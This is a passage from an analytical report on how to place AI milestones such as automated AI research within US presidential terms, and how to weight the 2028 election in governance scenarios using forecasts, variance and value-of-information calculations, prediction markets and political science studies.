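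The spring and summer dates may already be too late. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

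They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The evidence is recent and comes from one company, and METR would not be surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion. Nine days later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts now thought even superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

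Other projections fall between the November dates and the Redwood median. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. It also notes that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, though he has a commercial interest in AI progress.

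Forecasters outside this circle usually expect the milestones later. In October 2026, FutureSearch (2026) estimated about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing its own threshold for automated AI research before the end of 2027. Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the relevant thresholds as not reached. The forecast is narrower than one about whether any company reaches the milestone, since it depends on what one company reports about itself.

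Some of the slow forecasts now look too slow. METR (2025) described a survey that asked how likely a central measure of AI progress was to speed up threefold by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with strong track records. By November 2026, METR's range for Anthropic already included a threefold speed-up, although that range and the survey used different measures.

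Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are later still, but they concern a different milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050, according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). The survey's definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. AI could automate AI research long before it meets that definition.

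Definitions explain some of the spread in forecasts. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but that figure comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which is very old for this subject. They find that different wording can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, and that people in the same organisation reach very different conclusions from the same data. A writer should therefore try several medians before deciding which president to put in the story.

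### Which term the milestone falls in

Comparing a median forecast with a calendar requires a full probability distribution. A common choice for waiting times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. It rules out negative waits and allows very long ones. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.8, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true wait is within a factor of 2.2 of the median.

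The chance that the milestone arrives within *t* years is

P = Φ(ln(*t* / *m*) / 0.8)

where *m* is the median wait in years and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which spreadsheets include. Counting from 5 December 2026, the inauguration of January 2029 is 2.13 years away and that of January 2033 is 6.13 years away. Kokotajlo's July median, the end of 2028, is 2.07 years away.

For the 2029 inauguration, ln(2.13 / 2.07) / 0.8 is about 0.04, and Φ(0.04) is 51%. For the 2033 inauguration, ln(6.13 / 2.07) / 0.8 is about 1.36, and Φ(1.36) is 91%. So the milestone has a 51% chance of arriving before the 2029 inauguration, a 40% chance of arriving in the next presidential term, and a 9% chance of arriving later. The table repeats the calculation for two other medians.

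| Median date | Comparable forecast | Before 20 January 2029 | In the next term | After 20 January 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | The latest median that fits Lifland and colleagues | 80% | 18% | 1% |
| End of 2028 | Kokotajlo in July | 51% | 40% | 9% |
| December 2030, four years away | Redwood Research, early 2031 | 22% | 49% | 30% |

Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. A writer who can't choose between the second and third rows can average them, which gives about 36%, 44% and 19%.

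A timeline should list the period between the 2028 election and the inauguration separately, because the outgoing president still makes the decisions after voters have chosen a successor. With the July median, the milestone has a 46% chance of arriving before election day and a 5% chance of arriving in the 74 days between the election and the inauguration.

The standard deviation of 0.8 is an assumption and may be too low. The Redwood forecasts of 30% by the end of 2028 and a median of early 2031 fit a lognormal with a standard deviation of about 1.1, counting from April 2026. Halstead's two August figures fit one with a standard deviation of about 1.5 and a median near the end of 2028. If the median stays at the end of 2028 and the standard deviation rises from 0.8 to 1.5, the chance of arrival before the 2029 inauguration is still 51%, because the median is so close to that date. But the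 chance of arrival during the next term falls from 40% to 26%, and the chance of a later arrival rises from 9% to 23%.

The same method works for other capitals. If the 21st and 22nd Chinese Party congresses both open around 1 November, the milestone has about a 75% chance of arriving between them under the July median and a 66% chance under the December 2030 median. Under either median, the leaders who emerge from the 2027 congress are therefore more likely to be in office when the milestone arrives than the winner of the next US presidential election. The chance that it arrives before a new European Commission starts in December 2029 is 68% under the July median and 36% under the December 2030 median.

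The AI Futures Project has stated since August that its forecasts, and therefore all these shares, assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A scenario about governance usually includes branches in which a government does slow AI down. In those branches, the writer has to move the milestone later and recalculate the shares.

### The president before the milestone

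Companies may reach a milestone in 2030 under rules made before 2029, or under none, because a new president's rules take time to come into force. Suppose a new president starts work on a licensing rule on inauguration day, 20 January 2029, and it takes 18 months, so that it binds companies from 20 July 2030. With the July median, there is a 76% chance that the milestone arrives before the rule takes effect. With a median of December 2030, the chance is still 45%, of which 22 percentage points fall under the current president and the rest under the new president before the rule takes effect.

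Treaties also need preparation. The 2029 deal with China in *AI 2040* depends on technology for monitoring data centres, which *Introducing Plan A* estimates would take one to two years to prepare. To have it ready by the spring of 2029, engineers would have to start between the spring of 2027 and the spring of 2028, under the current president. Private funders can pay for some of this, but a government that had tested the equipment would be in a better position to offer a deal. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo's list of useful early steps includes chip tracking, whistleblower protection and more AI expertise inside government. A president could begin all three before deciding whether to slow AI down.

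Different milestones may also arrive under different presidents. Redwood Research estimates a median gap of about 1.75 years between AI R&D parity and AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything, provided that parity comes before 2035. If parity came in the autumn of 2028 and the gap were typical, the second milestone would arrive in the summer of 2030, under the next president. Redwood notes that its separate medians for the two milestones are about 3.5 years apart, twice the expected gap, because each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up and push the later median further out. A writer who places each milestone at its own median will therefore make the interval between them too long and may put an extra election in it.

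A small change in the pace of AI progress can move a milestone from one presidency to the next. The August update from the AI Futures Project includes a simple model of "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The model assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 and expected the automated coder to arrive when it reached about 20, so the part above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. He estimated five months per doubling, which puts the milestone 21 months away, in May 2028. Seven months per doubling would put it 30 months away, in February 2029, a few weeks into a new presidency. Nobody can currently measure the doubling time precisely enough to tell five months from seven.

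A delay has the same effect. If a pause, a chip shortage or a new testing requirement added six months to every possible arrival date, the chance of AI R&D automation before the 2029 inauguration would fall from 51% to 38%, again using the July median. That would shift 13 percentage points of probability from the current president to later ones.

The legal form of a pause matters as much as its length. If a president imposed one by executive order in the summer of 2028, the successor could end it on 20 January 2029. If an agency imposed it through a rule finished that summer, Congress might be able to cancel it within months. If Congress passed it as a law, the new president would need a majority in both houses to repeal it, and usually 60 votes in the Senate.

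## How to weight an election outcome

Once a writer knows which presidential term a milestone is likely to fall in, they still have to decide how much the story should depend on who wins the election. They can't decide this from the odds alone, because even a very close race matters little if both candidates would sign the same AI bills.

### The branch weight

Suppose the governance outcome is again whether the US requires licences for the most capable AI models by the end of 2030. Candidate A wins the election with probability *p*, and candidate B with probability 1 − *p*. The chance of licences is *g*₁ if A wins and *g*₂ if B wins. Before the vote, the overall chance is

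*g* = *p* × *g*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *g*₂

The variance, *g*(1 − *g*), is a common measure of uncertainty for a yes-or-no outcome with probability *g*. It is zero when the outcome is certain and highest, at 0.25, when the chance is 50%. It also equals the average squared error of a forecaster who gives the probability *g*, counting the outcome as 1 if licences come and 0 if they don't.

The election result moves the forecast from *g* to either *g*₁ or *g*₂. A little algebra gives the size of each move:

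- If A wins: *g*₁ − *g* = (1 − *p*)(*g*₁ − *g*₂)
- If B wins: *g*₂ − *g* = −*p*(*g*₁ − *g*₂)

Squaring each move, multiplying it by its probability and adding the two gives

*p*(1 − *p*)²(*g*₁ − *g*₂)² + (1 − *p*)*p*²(*g*₁ − *g*₂)² = *p*(1 − *p*)(*g*₁ − *g*₂)²

This is the branch weight, the part of the variance that lies between the two branches. It disappears once the winner is known, but the variance within each branch remains. Dividing the branch weight by *g*(1 − *g*) gives its share of the total variance.

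In an invented example, A has a 55% chance of winning the election, and the chance of licences is 45% if A wins and 25% if B wins.

- Overall chance of licences: 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.36
- Total variance: 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.2304
- Branch weight: 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.20² = 0.0099
- Share: 0.0099 / 0.2304 = 4.3%

The election accounts for about 4% of the uncertainty about licences. The same calculation gives 12% for the tree at the start of the report, where the race was even and the chances were 40% and 10%.

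The formula uses the probability *p* only through *p*(1 − *p*), which changes slowly when *p* is near 0.5. It is 0.25 for an even race, 0.24 when the favourite has a 60% chance of winning, and 0.21 at 70%. The difference in policy is squared, so raising it from 20 points to 30 multiplies the branch weight by 2.25. A writer with a day to research an election should therefore spend most of it on what each candidate would do about AI, and very little on whether the favourite's chance is 52% or 58%.

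### Why 20 points explain so little

In the example, a forecaster is still very unsure about licences after the election. The forecast rises from 36% to 45% if A wins, which is closer to 50% and so less certain, and falls to 25% if B wins. Knowing the winner reduces the average squared error only from 0.2304 to 0.2205.

When the race and the governance outcome are both close to even, the share is roughly the square of the difference:

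| Chance of licences under A and B | Difference | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 10 points | 1% |
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 4% |
| 65% and 35% | 30 points | 9% |
| 75% and 25% | 50 points | 25% |
| 85% and 15% | 70 points | 49% |

To resolve half of the uncertainty about a policy, an election would need to have outcomes under which the policy's probability differs by about 70 percentage points, and differences that large are rare. Whether the US licenses AI models will usually depend more on other factors, such as an accident, a court ruling or the pace of the technology.

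A factor can explain a small share of the variance and still have a large effect. In an American trial in the 1980s, 104 of about 11,000 doctors who took aspirin had a heart attack, compared with 189 of about 11,000 who took a placebo. By the formula above, aspirin explained about 0.1% of the variance in who had a heart attack. The researchers ended that part of the trial early because the benefit was so clear.

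Someone who can influence the election, or who must prepare for its result, is in a similar position. If electing A really causes the 20-point difference, a campaigner who wants licences should care a great deal about it. The share of variance measures how much a forecaster learns, not how much is at stake.

Suppose preparing early for licensing saves a company $10 million if licensing is introduced and is wasted if it isn't.

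If preparation costs $3 million and the company has to decide today, it should prepare, since the expected saving is $3.6 million. If it can wait for the election at no cost, it should wait and prepare only if A wins, because the expected saving under B is $2.5 million. Waiting raises the expected gain from $600,000 to $825,000. If preparation costs $2 million and the branch weight is the same, the company should prepare whoever wins, so knowing the winner is worth nothing to it.

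### Ranking questions by value of information

The most direct test of this kind of ranking is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, in which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for questions whose answers would most change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They measured this by the value of information, or how much a forecaster expects to revise one forecast on learning the answer to another question.

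Their measure replaces squared differences with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no outcome, the divergence of a new probability *a* from an old probability *b* is

KL(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a* / *b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*))

The value of information is the average divergence over the two possible answers. In the notation of the election example, it is

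VOI = *p* × KL(*g*₁, *g*) + (1 − *p*) × KL(*g*₂, *g*)

Someone who is already nearly certain has little left to learn, so the value of information is divided by its maximum possible value, which is the entropy of the forecast, −*g* ln *g* − (1 − *g*) ln(1 − *g*). The result is the fraction of the uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. For the election example, the two divergences are 0.0171 and 0.0278, the value of information is 0.0219 and the maximum is 0.6534, which gives 3.4%, close to the 4.3% from the variance formula. The two measures usually agree on rankings, and the variance is easier to calculate by hand.

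The study began with hour-long interviews with 21 experts on AI or related risks and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. Interviewers asked each person to name events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate. A writing team turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later.

Eight superforecasters then rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. They spent around 20 minutes on each question that passed this first filter, and 11 experts rated a random few. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = 0.025). For questions due to resolve later, the ratio was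 eleven, but that result was not statistically significant.

No election question ranked high, because none got far enough for a proper rating. One interviewee proposed a question about the election of a president with much more extreme conspiracy beliefs than Donald Trump, but it did not pass the filter. Another mentioned a particular person running for president and doing well, as an example of a large positive political change. The team turned this answer into a question about the attitudes of young AI researchers and how often members of Congress mention AI safety, leaving out the candidacy.

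Questions about policy did somewhat better when the writers combined them with something else:

| Question | Score among superforecasters | Rank of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the world's response is ineffective | 6.34% | 1 |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel or other basics by 2030 | 3.55% | 2 |
| Governments build AI into nuclear weapons control by 2030, or related signs | 0.68% | 7 |
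| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention, by 2070 | 0.54% | 8 |
| An AI arms race with no clear winner by 2030 | 0.26% | 14 |
| The US limits computing capacity by 2050 | 0.13% | 17 |

Experts scored the question about political inattention much higher, at 10%, the second-highest score among the questions they rated. But that question also covers whether making AI systems safe is difficult, so nobody can tell how much of the score came from politics.

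A US election in 2028 should be far more informative about a licensing law in 2030 than about extinction by 2100, which is what the study asked about, so the study doesn't show that elections are uninformative in general. The scores still give a useful sense of scale. The invented election's 3.4% would have ranked third among the 23 questions, and even questions that experts designed to be as revealing as possible mostly removed less than 2% of the uncertainty.

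The study lists the five most popular Metaculus questions in July 2024, including one on who would win that year's US presidential election. McCaslin and colleagues thought only one of the five, on AI and the International Math Olympiad, was interesting mainly as an indicator of something more important. People follow elections for their own sake, and a scenario writer may include one for the same reason.

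The results have serious limits. Most of the second-ranked question's score came from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but expected it to raise the risk of extinction a hundredfold. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant. For questions resolving by 2030, the same people's quick and longer ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.03). One question that every superforecaster had scored at zero in the quick round finished third overall.

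The more basic limit is that the ratings measure how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody will know whether they do until the questions start to resolve in 2030. Many participants also found conditional forecasts hard and at first gave numbers that contradicted each other. The method is a good way to compare candidate branch points, but we don't yet know whether it picks the right ones.

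Two later projects built on it, though neither ranks an election. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast the extinction question, four of the most informative indicators, and extinction conditional on each indicator. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, used the method to help people discover what they believe. In one of her examples, an expert starts with a 10% chance for an event, thinks through a related question, and finds that the answers imply 13%.

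Molly's check is easy to apply to an election. A writer might first put the chance of licences at 30% and then give the figures in the example above, which imply 36%. The writer then has to change one of the numbers. Molly treats such an inconsistency as a sign that the related question was worth asking.

She also rules out any question that overlaps with the outcome. "A president who will sign a licensing law wins" would score well as a branch point only because it contains most of the answer. Her published code uses base-10 logarithms, although a comment labels the unit as bits. When a score is divided by the maximum, the unit cancels only if both use the same base.

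At a forecasting conference in 2023, she and her colleague Rajashree Agrawal had participants judge questions written by people and by a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which. On average, the participants found the model's questions more informative. The test was very small and the model is now far out of date, but the result suggests that a writer could use a language model to get a first list of branch points with little effort.

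### Where the odds come from two years ahead

A writer needs a value for *p*, even if the branch weight is not very sensitive to it. The three usual sources for the 2028 election are history, polls and betting markets, and as of December 2026 all of them are weak.

The historical base rate depends on which elections count as similar. From 1948 to 2024, the president's party kept the White House in 9 of 20 elections, or 45%. But Trump can't be elected again, and in the eight of those elections when the sitting president was not on the ballot, the president's party won only once, in 1988. That rate would give the Republicans about a 13% chance.

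Eight cases are too few to support such a low number. They are compatible with a true rate from nearly zero to 53%. In two of the seven defeats, 2000 and 2016, the losing party also won more votes nationwide. A sensible estimate from history alone lies between the two figures.

Polls are little use this far ahead. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien found that even at the start of the election year, presidential polls barely predict the result. They become informative during the spring and summer. FiveThirtyEight found before the 2016 election that polls taken a year ahead had missed the final margin by about 11 points on average. If errors of that size follow a bell curve, a candidate who leads by 5 points a year before the vote has only about a 64% chance of winning. Two years ahead, the parties haven't chosen their candidates, and the early leaders in the polls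 often lose the nomination. In late 2006, Hillary Clinton and Rudy Giuliani led the polls for the 2008 nominations, and both lost.

Markets combine history, polls and everything else that traders know. In a study of five presidential elections up to 2004, Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz found that the Iowa Electronic Markets were closer to the result than polls 74% of the time, and did especially well more than 100 days ahead. Erikson and Wlezien replied that this comparison used raw poll leads. They found that polls did better than the markets after correcting for the usual shrinking of early leads.

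One hundred days is also much shorter than two years. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen (2013) found that market prices are fairly well calibrated close to the event, but that prices for distant events overstate the chances of unlikely outcomes and understate the chances of likely ones. A trader who corrects such a price has to lock up money for a long time to earn a small profit.

Prediction-market prices below about 1% mean very little. Before the midterm elections, Polymarket's *Democratic Presidential Nominee 2028* gave the New York mayor Zohran Mamdani a 0.4% chance of the nomination, Barack Obama 0.3% and the YouTube star MrBeast 0.2%. None of them could legally serve as president. Mamdani was born in Uganda and is not a natural-born citizen, Obama has already won two terms, and MrBeast will be 30, five years below the minimum age. Traders had exchanged about $41 million on MrBeast, compared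 with $15 million on the favourite, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

The favourites also change quickly. Evans (2026), in *AOC and Ossoff Overtake Newsom in 2028 Democratic Presidential Nominee Prediction Markets*, reported on 26 August that Representative Ocasio-Cortez of New York and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia had overtaken Governor Gavin Newsom of California. The three were then fairly close in the Polymarket prices above, at about 21%, 16% and 15%.

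Ossoff won re-election in November. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Odds Put Ossoff Ahead in Early 2028 Presidential Field* (2026) puts his odds on 4 November at 24% for the nomination and 18% for the presidency, ahead of Ocasio-Cortez and Vice President JD Vance. His odds for the presidency had been 10.5% a day earlier.

A timeline that names the next president is very likely to be wrong, since even the market favourite had less than a one-in-five chance. It is much more likely to be right if it names only the winning party. Given the historical record, a 50% to 70% chance of a Democratic win seems a reasonable starting point, and the choice within that range hardly affects the branch weight.

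### The person and Congress

Two candidates of the same party may differ more on AI than the average Democrat and the average Republican do. The formula extends to any number of outcomes. If outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and leads to licences with probability *g*ᵢ, the branch weight is the sum of *p*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ − *g*)² over all outcomes. Splitting an outcome into finer ones can raise the branch weight but cannot lower it.

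Suppose A in the earlier example is a party with two candidates, each with a 27.5% chance of becoming president. Licences have a 65% chance under one and 25% under the other, so the party's average is still 45%. Knowing which candidate wins removes 14% of the variance, over three times as much as knowing only which party wins. Licences are equally likely under the second candidate and B, so a forecaster would learn nothing about licences from a general election between those two. In such a case the party's primary is the better branch point, as Herd suggested for AI policy in 2028.

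These numbers are hard to estimate for real candidates, even those with a record on AI. As governor, Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder transparency law in 2025. A forecaster could read that as support for moderate regulation or as reluctance to regulate further. Other candidates have less of a record on AI.

Control of Congress matters most when the governance outcome requires a new law. The next table divides the original example into four outcomes and keeps the same averages for A and B.

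| Result in 2028 | Probability | Chance of licences |
|---|---|---|
| A wins, A's party controls both houses | 35% | 53% |
| A wins, A's party does not control both | 20% | 31% |
| B wins, B's party controls both houses | 25% | 21% |
| B wins, B's party does not control both | 20% | 30% |

The branch weight rises from 0.0099 to 0.0170, and the share of variance from 4.3% to 7.4%. In these invented figures, the chance of licences under a divided government is almost the same with either president, so a writer could merge the second and fourth rows and lose almost nothing.

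The probabilities in such a table are not independent, because voters who choose a president mostly choose the same party for Congress. The last six incoming presidents, from Bill Clinton in 1993 to Donald Trump in 2025, took office with their party in control of both houses, although two of them needed the vice president's casting vote in the Senate. Multiplying the chance of winning the White House by the chance of winning Congress would therefore give too much weight to divided government. It is better to estimate each combination directly, as McCaslin and colleagues did for the 16 combinations of their four most informative questions. Because the task was demanding, they gave it only to the superforecasters, and seven responded.

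When the governance outcome depends on an executive order, splitting the scenario by control of Congress adds little, and who is president matters more. The right level of detail therefore depends on the outcome the scenario tracks.

### A conditional forecast is not an effect

The figures *g*₁ and *g*₂ are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities given that A or B has won. The difference between them is not necessarily the effect of electing A, because the worlds in which A wins may differ in other ways from the worlds in which B wins.

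In an example with invented numbers, there is a 50% chance of a serious AI accident before the election. An accident helps A, who has campaigned on AI safety, and it makes licences more likely under either president.

| | A's chance of winning | Licences if A wins | Licences if B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| No accident | 30% | 30% | 20% |

A's overall chance of winning is still 55%. If A wins, there is a 73% chance that an accident has happened and about a 45% chance of licences. If B wins, those chances are 22% and about 24%. The gap between the two licence forecasts is about 20 points, as in the first example. But electing A raises the chance of licences by only 10 points, whether or not there has been an accident. The other 10 points arise because an accident is more likely to have happened in the worlds where A wins.

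A forecaster who learns only that A has won should use the 20-point gap, because A's victory is partly evidence that an accident has happened. But a donor who wants to know what effect A's victory would have should use the 10-point figure.

A timeline writer should usually use the smaller number too, because by the time the story reaches November 2028, the writer has already decided whether it contains an accident. With or without the accident, the election explains only about 1% of the remaining variance. The accident explains nearly 7% of the original variance, so it is the better place to branch. Before setting *g*₁ and *g*₂, the writer should list the earlier events that could affect both the vote and the policy, and decide which ones happen.

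Even experts' conditional forecasts combine what an event reveals about risk with how it changes that risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees study, experts thought extinction would be about 1.9 times as likely if AI systems shut many people out of their money, votes or freedom of movement by 2030. Such an event would be a sign that AI is dangerous, but it could also lower the risk by frightening governments into acting.

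The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that the experts may not have expected this kind of event to prompt a useful response. In a related project with many of the same people, the concerned group thought a series of deadly or very costly AI incidents would make extinction less likely. The researchers had not asked anyone to separate causes from correlations, so the figures can't show which consideration mattered most.

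### Hanson's decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that markets can usefully inform decisions. In what he calls a decision market, people trade on an outcome under a condition, and the organiser cancels all trades if the condition isn't met. For example, a trader might pay 45 cents for a contract that, if A wins, pays a dollar if licences come and nothing if they don't. If A loses, the trader gets the 45 cents back. The price should settle near the market's estimate of *g*₁, and a second market would estimate *g*₂ in the same way.

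In one of his examples, investors could trade a company's shares on the condition that its chief executive leaves by a certain date, and separately on the condition that the chief executive stays. If the price is higher on the condition that the executive leaves, the board should consider a change. In his larger proposal, futarchy, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy when traders expected the measure to be higher with the policy than without it.

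Hanson's case rests on incentives. Traders make money if they are right and lose it if they are wrong, unlike most commentators and official advisers. Anyone who thinks a price is mistaken can trade to correct it. Attempts to manipulate the price attract better-informed traders, who can profit by trading against the manipulator. A single public number backed by money would be attractive for AI policy, where experts disagree widely.

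The objection from the accident example also applies to conditional markets. Traders profit by predicting what will happen if A wins, and they don't need to know why. A board often dismisses its chief executive because the company is in trouble, so the market's price for the shares if the executive leaves may be low even when leaving would help. The blogger Dynomight argues at length that prices in conditional markets do not in general show what causes what.

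The odds on Ossoff illustrate the problem. Dividing his 18% chance of the presidency by his 24% chance of the nomination implies a 75% chance of winning if nominated. That is a fair estimate of his chances given that he is nominated, subject to the weaknesses of early market prices, but it doesn't measure how much nominating him would improve the Democrats' chances. He may be more likely to win the nomination if he proves a strong campaigner, or if the party's voters feel confident enough to pass over more familiar names, and those worlds may be good for any Democrat.

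Hanson's main reply to this bias is that prices can be read as estimates of a decision's effects if the decision makers know no more than the traders and decide as soon as the market closes, because their choice then reveals nothing new. Organisers can encourage these conditions by announcing the time of the decision and letting the decision makers trade. A second reply is to decide a small fraction of cases at random and cancel all trades in the others. In the random cases, nothing can influence both the decision and the outcome.

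Both replies work better for a company than for a presidential election. Nobody will choose a president by lottery, and the voters of 2028 will act on two years of news that today's traders haven't seen. The first reply gets stronger as the election approaches. By the evening before the vote, traders know about the economy, the scandals and any AI accident, and their main uncertainty is how many people will vote for each candidate. Conditional prices at that point are much closer to the effects of the election outcome than prices two years earlier.

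Erik Snowberg, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz used a version of this idea to study earlier elections. On election day in 2004, faulty exit polls briefly made a John Kerry victory look likely, but the vote count then pointed to George W. Bush. Little else of importance changed during those hours, so share price movements mostly reflected what investors expected from a Kerry or Bush presidency.

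The same method could work for AI policy in 2028 if enough people were trading contracts on licences on election night. Suppose A's chance rose from 50% to 95% during the count, and the price of the licence contract rose by 4.5 points. The implied effect of electing A would be 4.5 / 0.45, or 10 points. This estimate would come too late for anyone writing a timeline now, but they could use it to correct the branches soon after the vote.

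A writer who wants an estimate sooner can ask for narrower conditional forecasts, such as the chance of licences if A wins after an accident and the chance if B does. This removes the confounding from accidents, although other common causes remain. But each added condition leaves fewer people with a well-founded opinion, and a market on such a specific question might attract hardly any traders. For most timelines, careful answers from a few knowledgeable people about two or three earlier events will probably be more useful.

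## How far elections have changed policy, and AI policy

An election's branch weight depends mostly on how differently the two possible winners would act. Past elections give some idea of how large such differences are, but events that influence both the vote and the policy can make them look larger than they are. The best studies use elections decided almost by chance, or moments when news about the winner arrived and little else happened.

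### What traders expected from Bush and Kerry

Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Partisan Impacts on the Economy*, measured how financial markets moved with George W. Bush's chances of re-election in 2004. Every ten minutes from noon on election day until six the next morning, they recorded the price of a contract that paid $10 if Bush won. They compared it with the prices of futures on shares, bonds, currencies and oil, which traded through the night. When faulty exit polls leaked in the afternoon, Bush's implied chance of winning fell from about 55% to 30%, and share prices fell by nearly 1%. During the count, his chance rose to 95% and shares rose by about 1.5%.

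From the whole set of price changes, they estimated that US shares were worth 1.5% to 2% more under Bush than they would have been under John Kerry, and that ten-year interest rates were a little over a tenth of a percentage point higher. The 2000 election gave similar results, with an effect on shares of at least 1.5%. For elections back to 1880, they used old betting odds to measure how surprising each result was, and found that electing a Republican typically raised share prices by 2% to 3%.

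They also tried the more obvious method of comparing daily share prices with Bush's chances over the 17 months before the vote. The apparent effect was about ten times larger, and much of it arose because good economic news both raised share prices and helped Bush. For oil, this method even showed an effect in the wrong direction, because lower oil prices helped Bush but traders expected higher prices if he won. These distortions are larger than the one in the previous section's invented example, where an AI accident doubled the apparent effect of an election.

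A 2% effect is small compared with everything else that moves share prices. In an even race, the branch weight is 0.25 × 0.02², or 0.0001. If the standard deviation of a year's change in share prices is 16%, the variance is 0.0256, so the election accounts for about 0.4% of the uncertainty about prices a year later.

An election may change one policy greatly yet barely move share prices, because prices combine the expected effects of every policy. Snowberg and colleagues measured what traders expected, which may differ from what the presidents would have done, and they could not tell which of Bush's policies moved the market. Their most precise estimates compare Bush with two particular opponents.

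### Party control of American states

*Incremental Democracy* (Caughey, Warshaw and Xu, 2017) measured how liberal each state's policies were in each year from 1936 to 2014, using a scale based on nearly 150 policies on matters such as tax, welfare, abortion and the environment. In a typical year, a state one unit higher on the scale than another has the liberal version of 14% more of the policies that have only two versions.

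They first compared states where a Democrat had barely won the governorship with states where a Democrat had barely lost. Because the winner of a very close election is nearly random, the two groups should otherwise be similar. A Democratic governor moved policy by about 0.03 units in the first year, and the largest plausible effect was about 0.07, or one percentage point of policies. The effect was close to zero until the 1970s and about 0.06 from 1980 onward.

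A narrow Democratic majority in a state's lower house moved policy by about 0.05 units after a year, but the effect had disappeared by the fourth year. One likely reason is that voters react, making a party that narrowly wins a legislature less likely to control it later.

Their second method followed all the states over time and adjusted for each state's policies in the previous two years. The immediate effects were smaller still, at 0.01 for a governor, 0.03 for the lower house and 0.02 for the upper house. Without that adjustment, the upper house figure would have been 0.27, so the simple comparison exaggerated the effect at least tenfold, as it did with share prices.

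Even in recent decades, a change of party in all three institutions moved policy by only about a tenth of the typical difference between two states. Caughey and colleagues note that otherwise similar legislators and presidents from opposite parties differ in their voting positions by one to four standard deviations, which is nearly a hundred times the effect of party control on policy. A scenario writer who bases the two branches on campaign speeches is therefore likely to greatly overstate how much policy would differ between them.

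Elections may have larger effects on AI policy. The scale averages many policies, so it can hide abrupt changes in some of them. After Republicans took full control of North Carolina in 2012, they cut unemployment insurance, repealed the estate tax and tightened restrictions on abortion. A governor also needs the legislature for most of these changes, while presidents have made much of US AI policy by executive order. Most state policies are old and have established supporters, whereas AI rules are new and easier to remove.

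Party control had larger effects in states where the two parties' legislators were further apart, but the American parties have not divided cleanly over AI. The most ambitious federal AI bill of June 2026 came from a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that House Democrats signalled strong opposition and that the Republican leadership was sceptical too. If the parties remain this mixed, the average difference between a Democratic and a Republican president on AI policy may be modest, even if particular candidates differ greatly.

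### New leaders with new supporters

Party is a rough guide to whether a new leader will change course. In *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (2015), the political scientists Michaela Mattes, Brett Ashley Leeds and Royce Carroll proposed that a better guide is whether the new leader depends on different groups in society than the predecessor did. A leader who inherits the predecessor's supporters has to keep the same people satisfied, while one with different supporters has a reason to change policy.

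They tested this with votes in the United Nations General Assembly between 1946 and 2008. For each change of leader, they recorded whether the successor relied on different supporters and whether the country's voting shifted. Voting shifted more when the supporters had changed, especially in countries that were not democracies. In a democracy, any leader has to satisfy a broad public and work through institutions that slow change.

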